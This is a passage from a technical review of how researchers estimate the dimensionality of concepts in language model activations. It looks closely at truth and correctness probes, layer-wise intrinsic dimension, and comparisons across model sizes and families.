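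The estimates reflect everything that differs between passages, so the peak doesn't show how many dimensions grammar takes up. Hernandez and Andreas's estimates for part of speech happen to be similar, at 4 to 10 dimensions, but they count linear directions for a single label.

Later studies partly agree on how dimension changes across layers. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, applied TwoNN, GRIDE and one other neighbour method to 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. They found that dimension clearly rose and then fell in the outputs of the MLP layers, but changed more gradually in the residual stream, where Cheng and colleagues had measured it. Chun and colleagues' corrected participation ratio also rose towards the middle layers of Llama 3 and then fell, so the pattern isn't specific to neighbour methods.

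By contrast, *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) reports that dimension decreases through the layers of BERT and a small DeepSeek model. Hadfield derived a new measure by applying TwoNN to a bell-shaped cloud of points, and followed the models' token embeddings through the layers instead of the last tokens of passages. The measure, the choice of tokens or the choice of models could explain the disagreement.

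In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that an entropy measure related to effective rank drops sharply in the middle layers. They cite an earlier study by Skean and colleagues as support, but Chun and colleagues cite the same study as support for a rise.

Chun and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, used one point per text, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used one point per token within a single text. Those tokens include the marker that opens the text, whose activation can be thousands of times longer than the others. If that activation is 1,000 times as long as each of 100 others, its direction accounts for at least 99.99% of the total squared length, and the set of points is almost one-dimensional. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues blocked the step that makes the first activation so large in Llama 3 8B, the drop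 disappeared. The middle layers of a model can therefore have their highest intrinsic dimension across texts while the activations within each text lie almost along a line.

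## One concept measured several ways: the dimensionality of truth

Truth is a useful test case because researchers have applied nearly all of these methods to it. They train probes on statements labelled true or false, or on right and wrong answers to questions, partly in the hope of building lie detectors. Their published estimates of truth's dimensionality include one, two, two to eight, and at least five.

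### Negated statements add a second direction

A probe trained on plain statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", can fail badly on statements that contain "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, worked out why. They took true and false statements on six topics, added a negated version of each, and recorded the activations at the final full stop. In Llama 3 8B they used layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. They modelled each activation as

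$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements of that topic and kind, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false, and $p$ is $+1$ for plain and $-1$ for negated. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements learns a mixture of the two, and the $t_P$ part misleads it when a "not" appears.

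This equation allows at most two truth directions, so the team also ran a less restrictive check. For each topic and kind of statement, they averaged the activations for true and false statements separately, then applied PCA to the averages. With plain statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, the first two components together explained more than 60% and were close to $t_G$ and $t_P$ (cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93). Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no clear third component.

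The two dimensions come from two labels, truth and negation. Together, these labels divide the statements into four groups, so the $K-1$ limit allows three directions: $t_G$, $t_P$ and one that separates plain statements from negated ones. Subtracting each set's average removed the third. Truth is a yes-or-no label, and $t_G$ alone predicts it well for both plain and negated statements, so the decoding dimension of truth is still 1. The second dimension describes how truth interacts with negation.

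The figure of two counts only the large directions. Up to 40% of the variance lay in other components, so a 95% variance cut-off would almost certainly have given a higher number. After the team removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. The team attributes this to features that correlate with truth within a single topic.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds two dimensions, using a different method. In 16 models, the weight vectors for "is true" and "is false" were not exact opposites. The pair had a rank of 2 and an effective rank of 1.73 or 1.93, depending on the type of probe. But any two vectors have a rank of 2 unless they are exactly parallel, and vectors estimated from noisy data almost never are. The effective rank is more informative, but it mainly reflects the angle between the two vectors.

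### The balance changes from layer to layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the same two directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, $t_G$ became the dominant direction and $t_P$ explained less of the variance. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace seems to reflect a transitional stage in the model's processing.

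If a researcher counts only those of these two directions that explain at least 20% of the variance, the count is 1 at layer 7 and 2 at layer 12. The direction counted at layer 7 is the one that reverses when a statement contains "not". At layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities had an AUC close to 0 on the negated versions, meaning it nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

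The direction also depends on the prompt and the task. When the team put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, probes trained with the question were almost perpendicular to those trained without it. Probes trained on simple facts did poorly on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on a two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version. The number of dimensions needed for truth in general could therefore grow as researchers add tasks, but the team did not estimate it.

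### Correctness in eleven models

Cho and colleagues studied answer correctness in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each paired with correct and incorrect answers. They gave each model a question with an answer and recorded the activation at the last token.

To count dimensions, they used partial least squares (PLS), which resembles PCA but finds directions that covary strongly with the label. They kept the first $k$ components, trained a linear probe on them, and tested it on held-out questions. The table shows the AUC. The last column applies the tolerance rule, allowing an AUC up to 0.05 below each model's best.

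| Model | 1 component | 2 components | Best | Components at best | 32 components | Needed within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 3 | 0.621 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.747 | 0.781 | 0.790 | 3 | 0.676 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.750 | 0.784 | 0.791 | 3 | 0.673 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.886 | 0.895 | 4 | 0.813 | 1 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.873 | 8 | 0.810 | 2 |
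| Gemma 2 2B | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.861 | 3 | 0.751 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.887 | 0.914 | 0.919 | 5 | 0.881 | 1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.828 | 0.882 | 0.896 | 5 | 0.843 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 5 | 0.849 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 2 | 0.890 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 2 | 0.939 | 1 |

Every model does best with 2 to 8 components and gets worse after that, so Cho and colleagues conclude that the correctness signal is "2–8 dimensional". With a tolerance of 0.05, nine models need one component and the other two models need two components. With a tolerance of 0.02, ten models need two components and Qwen2 1.5B needs three.

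The peaks are also nearly flat. In Qwen2 7B, the AUC changes by only 0.006 between three and eight components. When the team reran the sweep on that model with slightly different settings, the peak on TruthfulQA moved from 5 components to 12. The team notes that the AUCs at 12 (0.929) and 8 (0.924) differ by less than the noise, but noise of that size also makes the other peaks uncertain, including the same model's peaks at 2, 3 and 5 components on three other question sets.

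### What partial least squares counts

Let $s$ be the vector of covariances between each coordinate of the activation and the label. For a yes-or-no label, $s$ points along the difference between the two class averages. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the activations, the first $k$ PLS directions span the same subspace as

$$s,\ \Sigma s,\ \Sigma^2 s,\ \dots,\ \Sigma^{k-1}s$$

The label enters only through $s$. Each further vector is the previous one multiplied by $\Sigma$, which describes all variation in the activations, whether or not it relates to the label. The extra vectors let the regression correct for correlated noise. With enough of them, it reaches $\Sigma^{-1}s$, the direction of the ordinary least-squares probe.

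In the earlier example from Belrose and colleagues, PLS needs two components, although a single direction is enough to read the label. The feature $x_1$ and the label $z$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and $x_2 = x_1 + z$. The covariance vector is $s = (0, 1)$, so one PLS component uses only $x_2$ and has an AUC of 0.875. The next vector is $\Sigma s = (1, 2)$. With both components, the regression can form $x_2 - x_1$, which equals the label.

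Whitening the activations first turns $\Sigma$ into the identity matrix, so $\Sigma s = s$. One PLS component then gives the least-squares probe for any concept or model. Like the erasure count, the PLS count can therefore change under an affine map that leaves the sufficient dimension and the guarding rank unchanged. Cho and colleagues standardised each coordinate, which does not remove the correlations between them.

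A linear probe trained on $k$ PLS components still ends up with one direction in activation space, so the peaks at 2 to 8 components don't show that correctness occupies 2 to 8 dimensions. $k$ controls how far that direction can move from the difference between the class averages towards the least-squares direction. The least-squares direction cancels more noise but takes more data to estimate well. The peak marks the best compromise for a particular number of labelled examples, much as Njaradi and colleagues found for principal components. Cho and colleagues agree that the decline after the peak comes from fitting noise with limited labels, but they also treat the decline as evidence that few directions carry the signal.

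Cho and colleagues' results for linear discriminant analysis (LDA) support the estimation explanation. With two classes, LDA estimates the full least-squares direction. In GPT-2 its AUC was 0.549, compared with 0.719 for one PLS component and 0.766 for five. They attribute LDA's weak results partly to its limit of one direction, but one-component PLS has the same limit and beat LDA in all nine models they compared, though only by 0.002 in Qwen2 7B. A more likely cause is the error in estimating and inverting a large covariance matrix from a small sample.

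Penalising large weights also limits that error. In a comparison of nine models, a penalised probe on the full activations came within 0.03 of the AUC from an eight-component subspace. The penalised probe also has a single direction.

Classifiers with curved boundaries could have revealed a second dimension, because they aren't restricted to one weighted sum. Inside the eight-component subspace, nearest-neighbour and other nonlinear classifiers never beat the linear probe by more than 0.02. In Qwen2 7B, a classifier that fitted a separate covariance matrix to each class gained about 0.01. These results give little sign that correctness on these questions needs more than one direction.

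### Swapping, steering and erasing correctness

Cho and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on five models and got the best results with 5 dimensions for GPT-2, 1 for GPT-2 Large, and 3 for Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect in these models.

This doesn't justify the claim of 2 to 8 dimensions. One dimension came within 0.011 of the best AUC in all five models, so any reasonable tolerance gives an answer of 1. The search also made its swaps in stored activations, without running the language models, and aimed to flip a classifier's prediction. Its result therefore describes what the classifier uses, not the model's causal dimension.

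In their steering experiment, which did run the models, adding or subtracting a correctness direction changed Qwen2 7B's error rate from 52% to 61%. The effect in six models ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points. In Gemma 2 2B, which had the smallest effect, a random direction changed the error rate by 3.1 points the other way. Like any steering result, this doesn't measure the number of dimensions.

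R-LACE and INLP differed in the same way as they did for gender in BERT. Removing one direction with R-LACE reduced the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models. After 32 rounds of INLP, new probes still scored between 0.58 and 0.75.

A nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension, which isn't specific to correctness, gave 8 to 12 at the best layers.

### Directions that don't transfer between datasets

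Probes trained on TruthfulQA did poorly on other datasets. Across eight models, their average AUC on three other question sets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. On a fourth, HaluEval, their AUC was between 0.18 and 0.47, although probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98 or 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08. A probe trained to detect "correctness" on one dataset therefore relies partly on features specific to that dataset.

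Training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised the average to 0.73–0.91 in the five models with at least a billion parameters. The joint probe also uses a single direction, so these models must have one direction that works fairly well across datasets, alongside others that work on only one dataset. A sweep on TruthfulQA can't distinguish the general direction from the dataset-specific ones. A better test might follow Bürger and colleagues by computing the difference between correct and incorrect answers for each of many datasets, then counting the directions those differences span.

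A detector built from answers that a researcher supplied can also do worse on answers the model generates. On multiple-choice questions, one such detector had an AUC of 0.957 on supplied answers but only 0.688 on Qwen2 7B's own answers.

### One axis against a full probe

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) asked how much of truth a single direction captures. For pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", Vicidomini subtracted the false sentence's activation from the true sentence's, and took the direction along which these differences were largest overall. The table compares the AUC of this direction with the AUC of a full linear probe in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

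| Data | Pairs | Axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

CounterFact contains many obscure facts, and the model completed only 32% of a sample of them correctly. Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model doesn't know the facts, and still more when the data mix different kinds of fact.

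The gap in AUC between the full probe and the axis measures how much worse the axis is than a better-chosen direction. It doesn't measure dimension, because the full probe also uses only one direction. Suppose truth always shifts the activation by 2 units along one direction, while an unrelated difference within each pair varies along another with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The average squared differences are 4 and 9, so the method picks the unrelated direction as the axis. The axis then has an AUC of 0.5 and the full probe an AUC of 1, although truth is one-dimensional.

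Something similar happened when Vicidomini mixed plain and negated statements. The leading direction was almost parallel to the polarity-sensitive direction (cosine similarity 0.959) but far from parallel to the general one (0.157). Yet at about the same depth, the general direction separated true from false negated statements with an AUC of 0.954. On the mixed CounterFact and TruthfulQA data, adding the second-largest direction raised the AUC only from 0.638 to 0.651, so that direction doesn't explain the gap either.

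The evidence for an effect of knowledge is also weak. The gaps for familiar facts and CounterFact differ by 0.011, which is less than the standard error of nearly 0.03 for an AUC of 0.938 from 45 pairs. Vicidomini measured the gap on CounterFact in 14 models and reports that it shrinks within each family as knowledge increases. The figures support this in Llama, and in Qwen with an exception, but not in Gemma or Granite. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B scored slightly lower on knowledge than the base version (34% against 36%) but had a far smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098). A gap can also be small because both scores are poor, as in OLMo 2 1B, where the axis scored 0.616 and the probe 0.644.

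Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop so that both sentences in a pair had the same last token. Without the full stop, the last token was part of the answer, and the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016, which would make truth look almost one-dimensional in all of them. Vicidomini attributes the drop to the identity of the answer word, since the axis separated true from false sentences slightly better than chance (an average AUC of 0.534) even before the first layer.

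### Several directions that each change the answer

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) instead searched for cones in which every direction controls whether a model answers "Yes" or "No" to simple statements. A cone is the set of all directions made by adding non-negative multiples of $k$ perpendicular vectors. Adding any direction in the cone should turn "No" into "Yes" for a false statement, and removing it should turn "Yes" into "No" for a true one. They also penalised changes to the model's responses to unrelated instructions. The table shows the percentage of answers that the intervention changed, averaged over directions sampled from each cone.

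| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B each have a truth cone of at least five dimensions, but the causal dimension in the first column is 1. The cone's dimension is the number of perpendicular directions that can each produce the effect on their own. Similarly, a lamp that is only ever on or off may have five switches that can each turn it off.

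It's also unclear whether these directions represent truth. The search rewards any direction that pushes the answer towards "Yes" when added and towards "No" when removed, and a direction that represents agreement would do this regardless of the statement. Because the search selects for the largest effect, it could also find dormant pathways.

The team's other evidence for extra structure is that most of the cone's vectors were nearly perpendicular to the difference between the averages for true and false statements. In Gemma 2 9B, all but the first vector had a cosine similarity of around one in a billion with that difference. Two unrelated directions in a 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.02, so the procedure itself probably made these vectors perpendicular to the difference.

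### Whether truth takes fewer dimensions in larger models

Neither the trend in the PLS peaks nor the trend in the cones is good evidence about the size of the representation. The two largest models peak at 2 and the others at 3 to 8, which could suggest that larger models represent correctness more compactly, but this trend disappears with a tolerance of 0.05. The cones suggest the opposite because they keep working at higher dimensions in the larger models, but this may partly reflect how well the search worked. In Qwen2.5 3B, the search did better with four dimensions than with two, although a four-dimensional cone contains two-dimensional ones that should do about as well as its average.

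Cho and colleagues also point out a confound. All three of their models below a billion parameters are base models, trained only to predict text, while all eight larger ones have had instruction tuning. The larger models' higher AUC and better transfer could come from size, tuning or both. Tuning alone can matter, since Vicidomini's gap differed by 0.091 between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. It differed by only 0.023 between the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2.

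The table sets the main results side by side.

| Method | Data | Number | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on averages of true and false statements | Plain and negated statements, Llama 3 8B, layer 12 | 2 | Large directions for truth and for its interaction with negation |
| Rank of "is true" and "is false" vectors | 16 models | 2 | The two vectors are not parallel |
| Full linear probe | Any yes-or-no truth label | 1 | The limit set by two classes |
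| PLS, best AUC | TruthfulQA, 11 models | 2–8 (12 in a rerun) | The best amount of noise correction for this sample |
| PLS, within 0.05 of the best | Same | 1 in nine models, 2 in two | Components needed for nearly the best AUC |
| Alignment search | Stored activations, 5 models | 1–5 at best, 1 within 0.02 | Dimensions to swap to flip a classifier |
| R-LACE | TruthfulQA, 5 models | 1 | Directions to remove to stop a linear probe |
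| INLP | Same | More than 32 | Rounds of removal, which also depend on correlations and sample size |
| Nearest-neighbour intrinsic dimension | TruthfulQA, best layers | 8–12 | Local variation of every kind |
| Gap between axis and full probe | True–false pairs, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.051–0.203 AUC | How poorly one particular direction was chosen |
| Truth cones | Yes-or-no answers, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B | At least 5 | Perpendicular directions that can each change the answer |

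## Comparing models of different sizes

How the dimension of correctness appeared to change with model size depended on the tolerance and on which models were instruction-tuned. Outside truth and correctness, most comparisons between sizes measure a model's overall geometry rather than the dimension of a single concept. As models get larger, dimension rises, falls, or stays level depending on the measure, even within one model family.

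### What rose, fell or stayed level

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured linear and intrinsic dimension on the same activations from seven Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and widths from 128 to 5,120. Their texts were 17-word sentences from an artificial grammar with 12 slots, each filled with one of 50 words. They recorded last-token activations for 10,000 sentences at a time and averaged the results over layers.

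Intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN, stayed near 10 at every width. The number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance rose in proportion to the width, with a correlation above 0.99. The pattern was the same for ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model is good enough, its intrinsic dimension reflects the number of free choices behind the sentences, a number that was the same for every model.

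The rise in linear dimension could come from very weak directions. Suppose 50 directions hold 90% of the variance in every model, and the other 10% is spread evenly over all the remaining directions. Reaching 99% then takes about 470 components at a width of 512 and about 3,690 at a width of 4,096, although the number of main directions is the same.

*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) provides a more controlled test of this kind of measure, using Llama-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, trained from scratch with only the inner width of their MLP layers changed. Doubling that width multiplied an entropy-based effective rank by 1.8 to 2.1, but the participation ratio of the same activations by only 1.3 to 1.5. The participation ratio also followed its trend much more loosely.

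Joshi and colleagues studied 28 models answering multiple-choice questions and also found little relation between intrinsic dimension and model size. Their estimates mostly lay between 5 and 37, for widths from 768 to 4,096. But in larger models, intrinsic dimension tended to peak earlier in the stack of layers and end lower. A lower final value was correlated with better answers among Llama models, but not across all the models that beat the baseline.

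In their study of object names, Xu and colleagues found that larger models needed more principal components to explain 95% of the variance, but that their permutation test kept fewer shared dimensions in larger models (1,180 in Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 1,537 in Qwen2.5-3B).

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, came closer to measuring the dimension of particular concepts. They wrote 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens and the greatest common divisor, in six forms, including English, Chinese, Python and mathematical notation. Their five models ranged from GPT-2 XL, with 1.6 billion parameters and a width of 1,600, to Llama 3.1 8B, with a width of 4,096. They averaged each concept's activations over its six forms, applied PCA to the 18 averages and kept the top $k$ components. They scored how consistently texts about the same concept lay closer together than texts about different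 concepts.

The score levelled off at 8 to 10 dimensions in every model and didn't change systematically with model size. But 18 averages span at most 17 dimensions, so the method couldn't have detected a model that used 100. Yuan and Su say they don't know whether the number would grow in models of 70 billion parameters or more.

Weilun Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* attracted attention in May 2026 for claiming a size threshold, though for alignment rather than the number of dimensions. Xu tested whether distances between activations line up more with the directions that the output layer reads than with random subspaces of the same size. The main comparison covered seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. During training, the late layers of models with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lost this alignment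 even as the models' predictions improved, while models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. Xu traced the loss to a few dominant directions that moved away from those the output layer reads. Removing these dominant directions restored the alignment, so the smaller models still had the predictive structure.

Xu's November rewrite of the paper, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), no longer includes the size trend. It reports that in all ten of its models, changing the final activation along the 5% of directions that the output layer amplifies least alters the prediction several times as much as random changes of equal length do. The earlier threshold is therefore weak evidence for a difference between small and large models until someone tests it again.

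### Width and Cover's counting argument

A linear probe can fit more arbitrary labels in a wider model. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of dividing $N$ points into two classes a linear boundary can achieve in $d$ dimensions. The points must be in general position, which means that no flat surface contains more of them than it has to, just as no line would contain three points scattered at random on a page. The share of all possible labellings that a linear classifier can fit perfectly is then

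$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{i}$$

This equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 when $N$ is at most $d+1$, and one half when $N = 2(d+1)$. For large $d$, it drops steeply near that value of $N$.

Suppose a researcher has 1,500 labelled examples. For a model with a width of 768, that is about twice the width, which is close to where the share of labellings a probe can fit perfectly drops steeply. A probe could perfectly fit about 84% of all possible labellings of 1,500 examples, but only about 6% with 1,600. For a model with a width of 8,192, 1,500 examples are less than a fifth of the width, so a probe could fit every possible labelling, including random ones.

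A perfect training score is therefore not evidence that the wider model represents the label. Held-out scores are still informative, but many different directions fit the training data equally well, so the direction the probe returns depends more on chance and on the probe's settings. This can add rounds to an erasure count, because each deleted direction is less accurate. The extra width can also distort control tasks that use the same words in training and testing. The probe has more room to memorise the words' arbitrary tags, so selectivity can fall even if both models represent the real label equally well.

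Cover's formula overstates the problem for some real probes. Activations often vary very little in many directions, and a penalty on large weights limits a probe's use of those directions. The number of dimensions the probe can effectively use may then be well below the model's width.

The number of examples can also differ between sizes, because larger models take more compute to run. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) estimated the rank of a covariance matrix of gradients, which describe how a model's output responds to small changes in its activations. It used 2,000 texts for models with up to 3 billion parameters, but only 200 for three models with 7 to 14 billion. It estimated 96 to 107 dimensions for the larger models. The 128 leading directions weren't stable between halves of the 200-text sample, so the paper treats these estimates as descriptions of the sample, not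 stable properties of the models.

### Regularisation strength

Using the same penalty for every model can make a comparison unfair, because the penalty's effect depends on the width and scale of the activations. Yuan and Su trained probes with a ridge penalty of 0.1 on about 54 examples in every model. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, the average squared length of an activation equals the width. A probe on a wider model can then produce the same scores with smaller weights, which reduces the penalty. Relative to that squared length, a penalty of 0.1 is about 2.6 times weaker at a width of 4,096 than at 1,600. The penalty is weaker still in models whose coordinates have larger values.

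These probes were trained to identify the concept in texts of one form and tested on texts of another. Their accuracy was 32.7% in GPT-2 XL and 52.8% in Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Yuan and Su thought this difference might reflect a qualitative change between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. When they limited the probes to the top ten concept directions, accuracy rose to 52.8% and 64.4%, and the gap narrowed from 20 points to 12. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from differences in how much irrelevant directions reduced the probes' accuracy. The second comparison is also weakened because Yuan and Su computed the ten directions from all the texts, including the test texts.

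### The choice of layer

Models of different sizes usually have different numbers of layers. Layer 6 is the last layer of Pythia 70M but less than a fifth of the way through Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers. Comparing the two at layer 6 would mix the effect of size with the effect of depth.

Comparing final layers doesn't solve the problem. Joshi and colleagues found lower final values in larger models, while Cheng and colleagues found that the peak in intrinsic dimension was higher in larger Pythia models. A researcher could therefore report that dimension falls with size by looking at the last layer, or that it rises by looking at the peak. An average over layers could stay level, as it did in the compositionality study, because a higher peak and a lower ending partly cancel out. (These studies also used different texts and estimators, so the layer may not explain the whole disagreement.)

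Joshi and colleagues found that models of different sizes had similar profiles when layers were compared by relative depth, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. But the same concept can appear at different relative depths in different models. Ghosh and Jiang could read concreteness using a single direction from the middle or later-middle layers in Qwen3-8B and Gemma2-9B, but from the early-middle layers in GPT-OSS-20B. They suspect that GPT-OSS's mixture-of-experts design, rather than its size, causes the difference. This design sends each token through only some of the network.

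### The best score and what the model knows

Larger models usually allow better predictions, which affects any rule based on a score. Yuan and Su's results show this with real data. They report scores for $k$ = 1, 3, 5, 8, 10, 14 and 17, and the table gives the smallest of these $k$ values that satisfies each rule.

| Rule | GPT-2 XL | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
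| Best score | 0.323 | 0.363 | 0.373 | 0.371 | 0.374 |
| Within 0.05 of its own best | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Within 0.01 of its own best | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| At least 0.32 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With a fixed threshold of 0.32, the number of dimensions the concepts seem to take up falls from 14 to 3 as models get larger. Most of that decline disappears when the threshold is set close to each model's own best score. The remaining difference is between GPT-2 XL and the other four models. GPT-2 XL is also the oldest of the five and the only one from its family.

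A model's knowledge of the test items can affect the estimated dimension even when no probe is involved. In Xu and colleagues' object-naming task, Llama-3.1-70B named 88% of the objects correctly with 24 examples in the prompt, and the smaller models named fewer. A small model's activations therefore include more cases where it failed to identify the object described. These cases could add scattered directions to the representation or blur distinctions that the model would otherwise make. A difference in dimension between two models could then reflect how many objects each recognises, even if both represent the objects they recognise in the same way.

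### Tokenisation

Models from different families divide text into different tokens. The last token of a sentence might be a whole word in one model and a fragment of a word in another, so the activation at the last token doesn't always correspond to the same point in the text. The texts may also differ. In the rewritten version of Xu's study, every model read documents cut to 128 tokens from the same section of a web collection, but the selection rules depended on each model's tokeniser, and the Pythia models shared only about 2% of the documents with the Llama and Qwen models. Comparisons within Pythia avoid this problem because all its models use the same tokeniser.

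### Training differences and depth

Training can affect geometry more than size does. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) applied a PCA-based measure to the MLP layers of several model families. The measure was 0.18 to 0.21 for Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and 0.08 to 0.11 for Llama models. The difference between the two families was much larger than the variation among the Qwen models, despite their tenfold range in size. The study couldn't identify which part of the training caused the difference, because that would require models with the same architecture and data, which aren't publicly available.

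*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found something similar for hyperbolicity, a measure of how closely the distances between points resemble those in a tree. Among models of about the same size, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had the lowest median (0.429) and the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 7B had the highest (0.633). Changing the size within a family shifted the median by only about 0.03. Geometry also differed between the versions of Qwen2.5 7B specialised for mathematics, code and following instructions. Hyperbolicity doesn't measure dimension, but these results show that it is risky to treat one model from each family as representative of its size.

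The amount and style of training also affect effective rank. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared 108 models and found that the effective rank of the output layer depended strongly on batch size and weight decay. Developers often change such settings when they train a larger model. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed effective rank through the training of OLMo and Pythia models and found three phases, across which it did not move steadily in one direction. Two models could therefore differ in effective rank because one is further through these phases.

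Using a single family avoids many of these differences but doesn't isolate width, because larger Pythia models are usually deeper as well as wider. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) separated the two and found that greater width made information about pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens significantly easier to distinguish, while adding layers had no clear effect. Pythia models of equal depth allow a cleaner comparison. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) uses the six-layer 14M, 31M and 70M models (widths 128, 256 and 512) and the 32-layer 2.8B and 6.9B models (widths 2,560 and 4,096).

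### Raw dimension and share of the width

The raw dimension is the number of directions a monitor has to track or an edit has to remove. Dividing it by the hidden width gives the share of the available space those directions fill. One number can rise while the other falls, as happens in *When Less is More* (2026), which used language models to compress long texts into a short series of embeddings and measured the embeddings' effective rank.

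| Model | Width | Effective rank | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 1,033 | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 1,169 | 23% |

The larger Qwen model uses 13% more dimensions than the smaller one, but the fraction of its width that it uses is less than half as large. Llama 3.2 models from 1 to 90 billion parameters show the same pattern.

Comparing the raw number of components can also exaggerate the difference between models. In Njaradi and colleagues' results for sentiment, the best number of principal components rose from 327 in Pythia 70M to 602 in Pythia 410M. But the width doubled from 512 to 1,024, so the share of available components barely changed, from 64% to 59%. Most of the increase could therefore come from the larger model having more components to choose from, rather than from it spreading sentiment over nearly twice as many dimensions.

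Dimensionality as a share of model width can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model. Yuan and Su's ten dimensions are 0.63% of the width of GPT-2 XL and 0.24% of the width of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method can't return more than 17 dimensions, so the share has to shrink in very wide models, as it does for any estimate limited by the number of classes.

Even when one concept fills a large share of the dimensions, other concepts may use the same ones. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained small four-layer encoders on up to 100 languages. They subtracted the embeddings of translated texts from one another and estimated how many dimensions these differences, which make up the language subspace, filled. In the one training set-up they examined, the language subspace grew as they added languages and reached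 50% of the available dimensions.

They proved that a model could need far fewer dimensions: 30 extra ones are enough to give each of 7,000 languages a distinct vector while keeping the vectors similar enough for translations to stay close together. The trained encoders didn't use such a compact arrangement. Their language subspace also overlapped heavily with the subspace for meaning, so the shares for different concepts can add up to more than 100%.

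The 50% figure also depends on the formula. Bafna and colleagues computed the participation ratio from singular values instead of the usual eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Suppose a model of width 512 has ten directions with a singular value of 10 and 500 directions with a singular value of 1. Their version gives 240 dimensions, or 47% of the width, while the ordinary participation ratio gives 22, or 4%.

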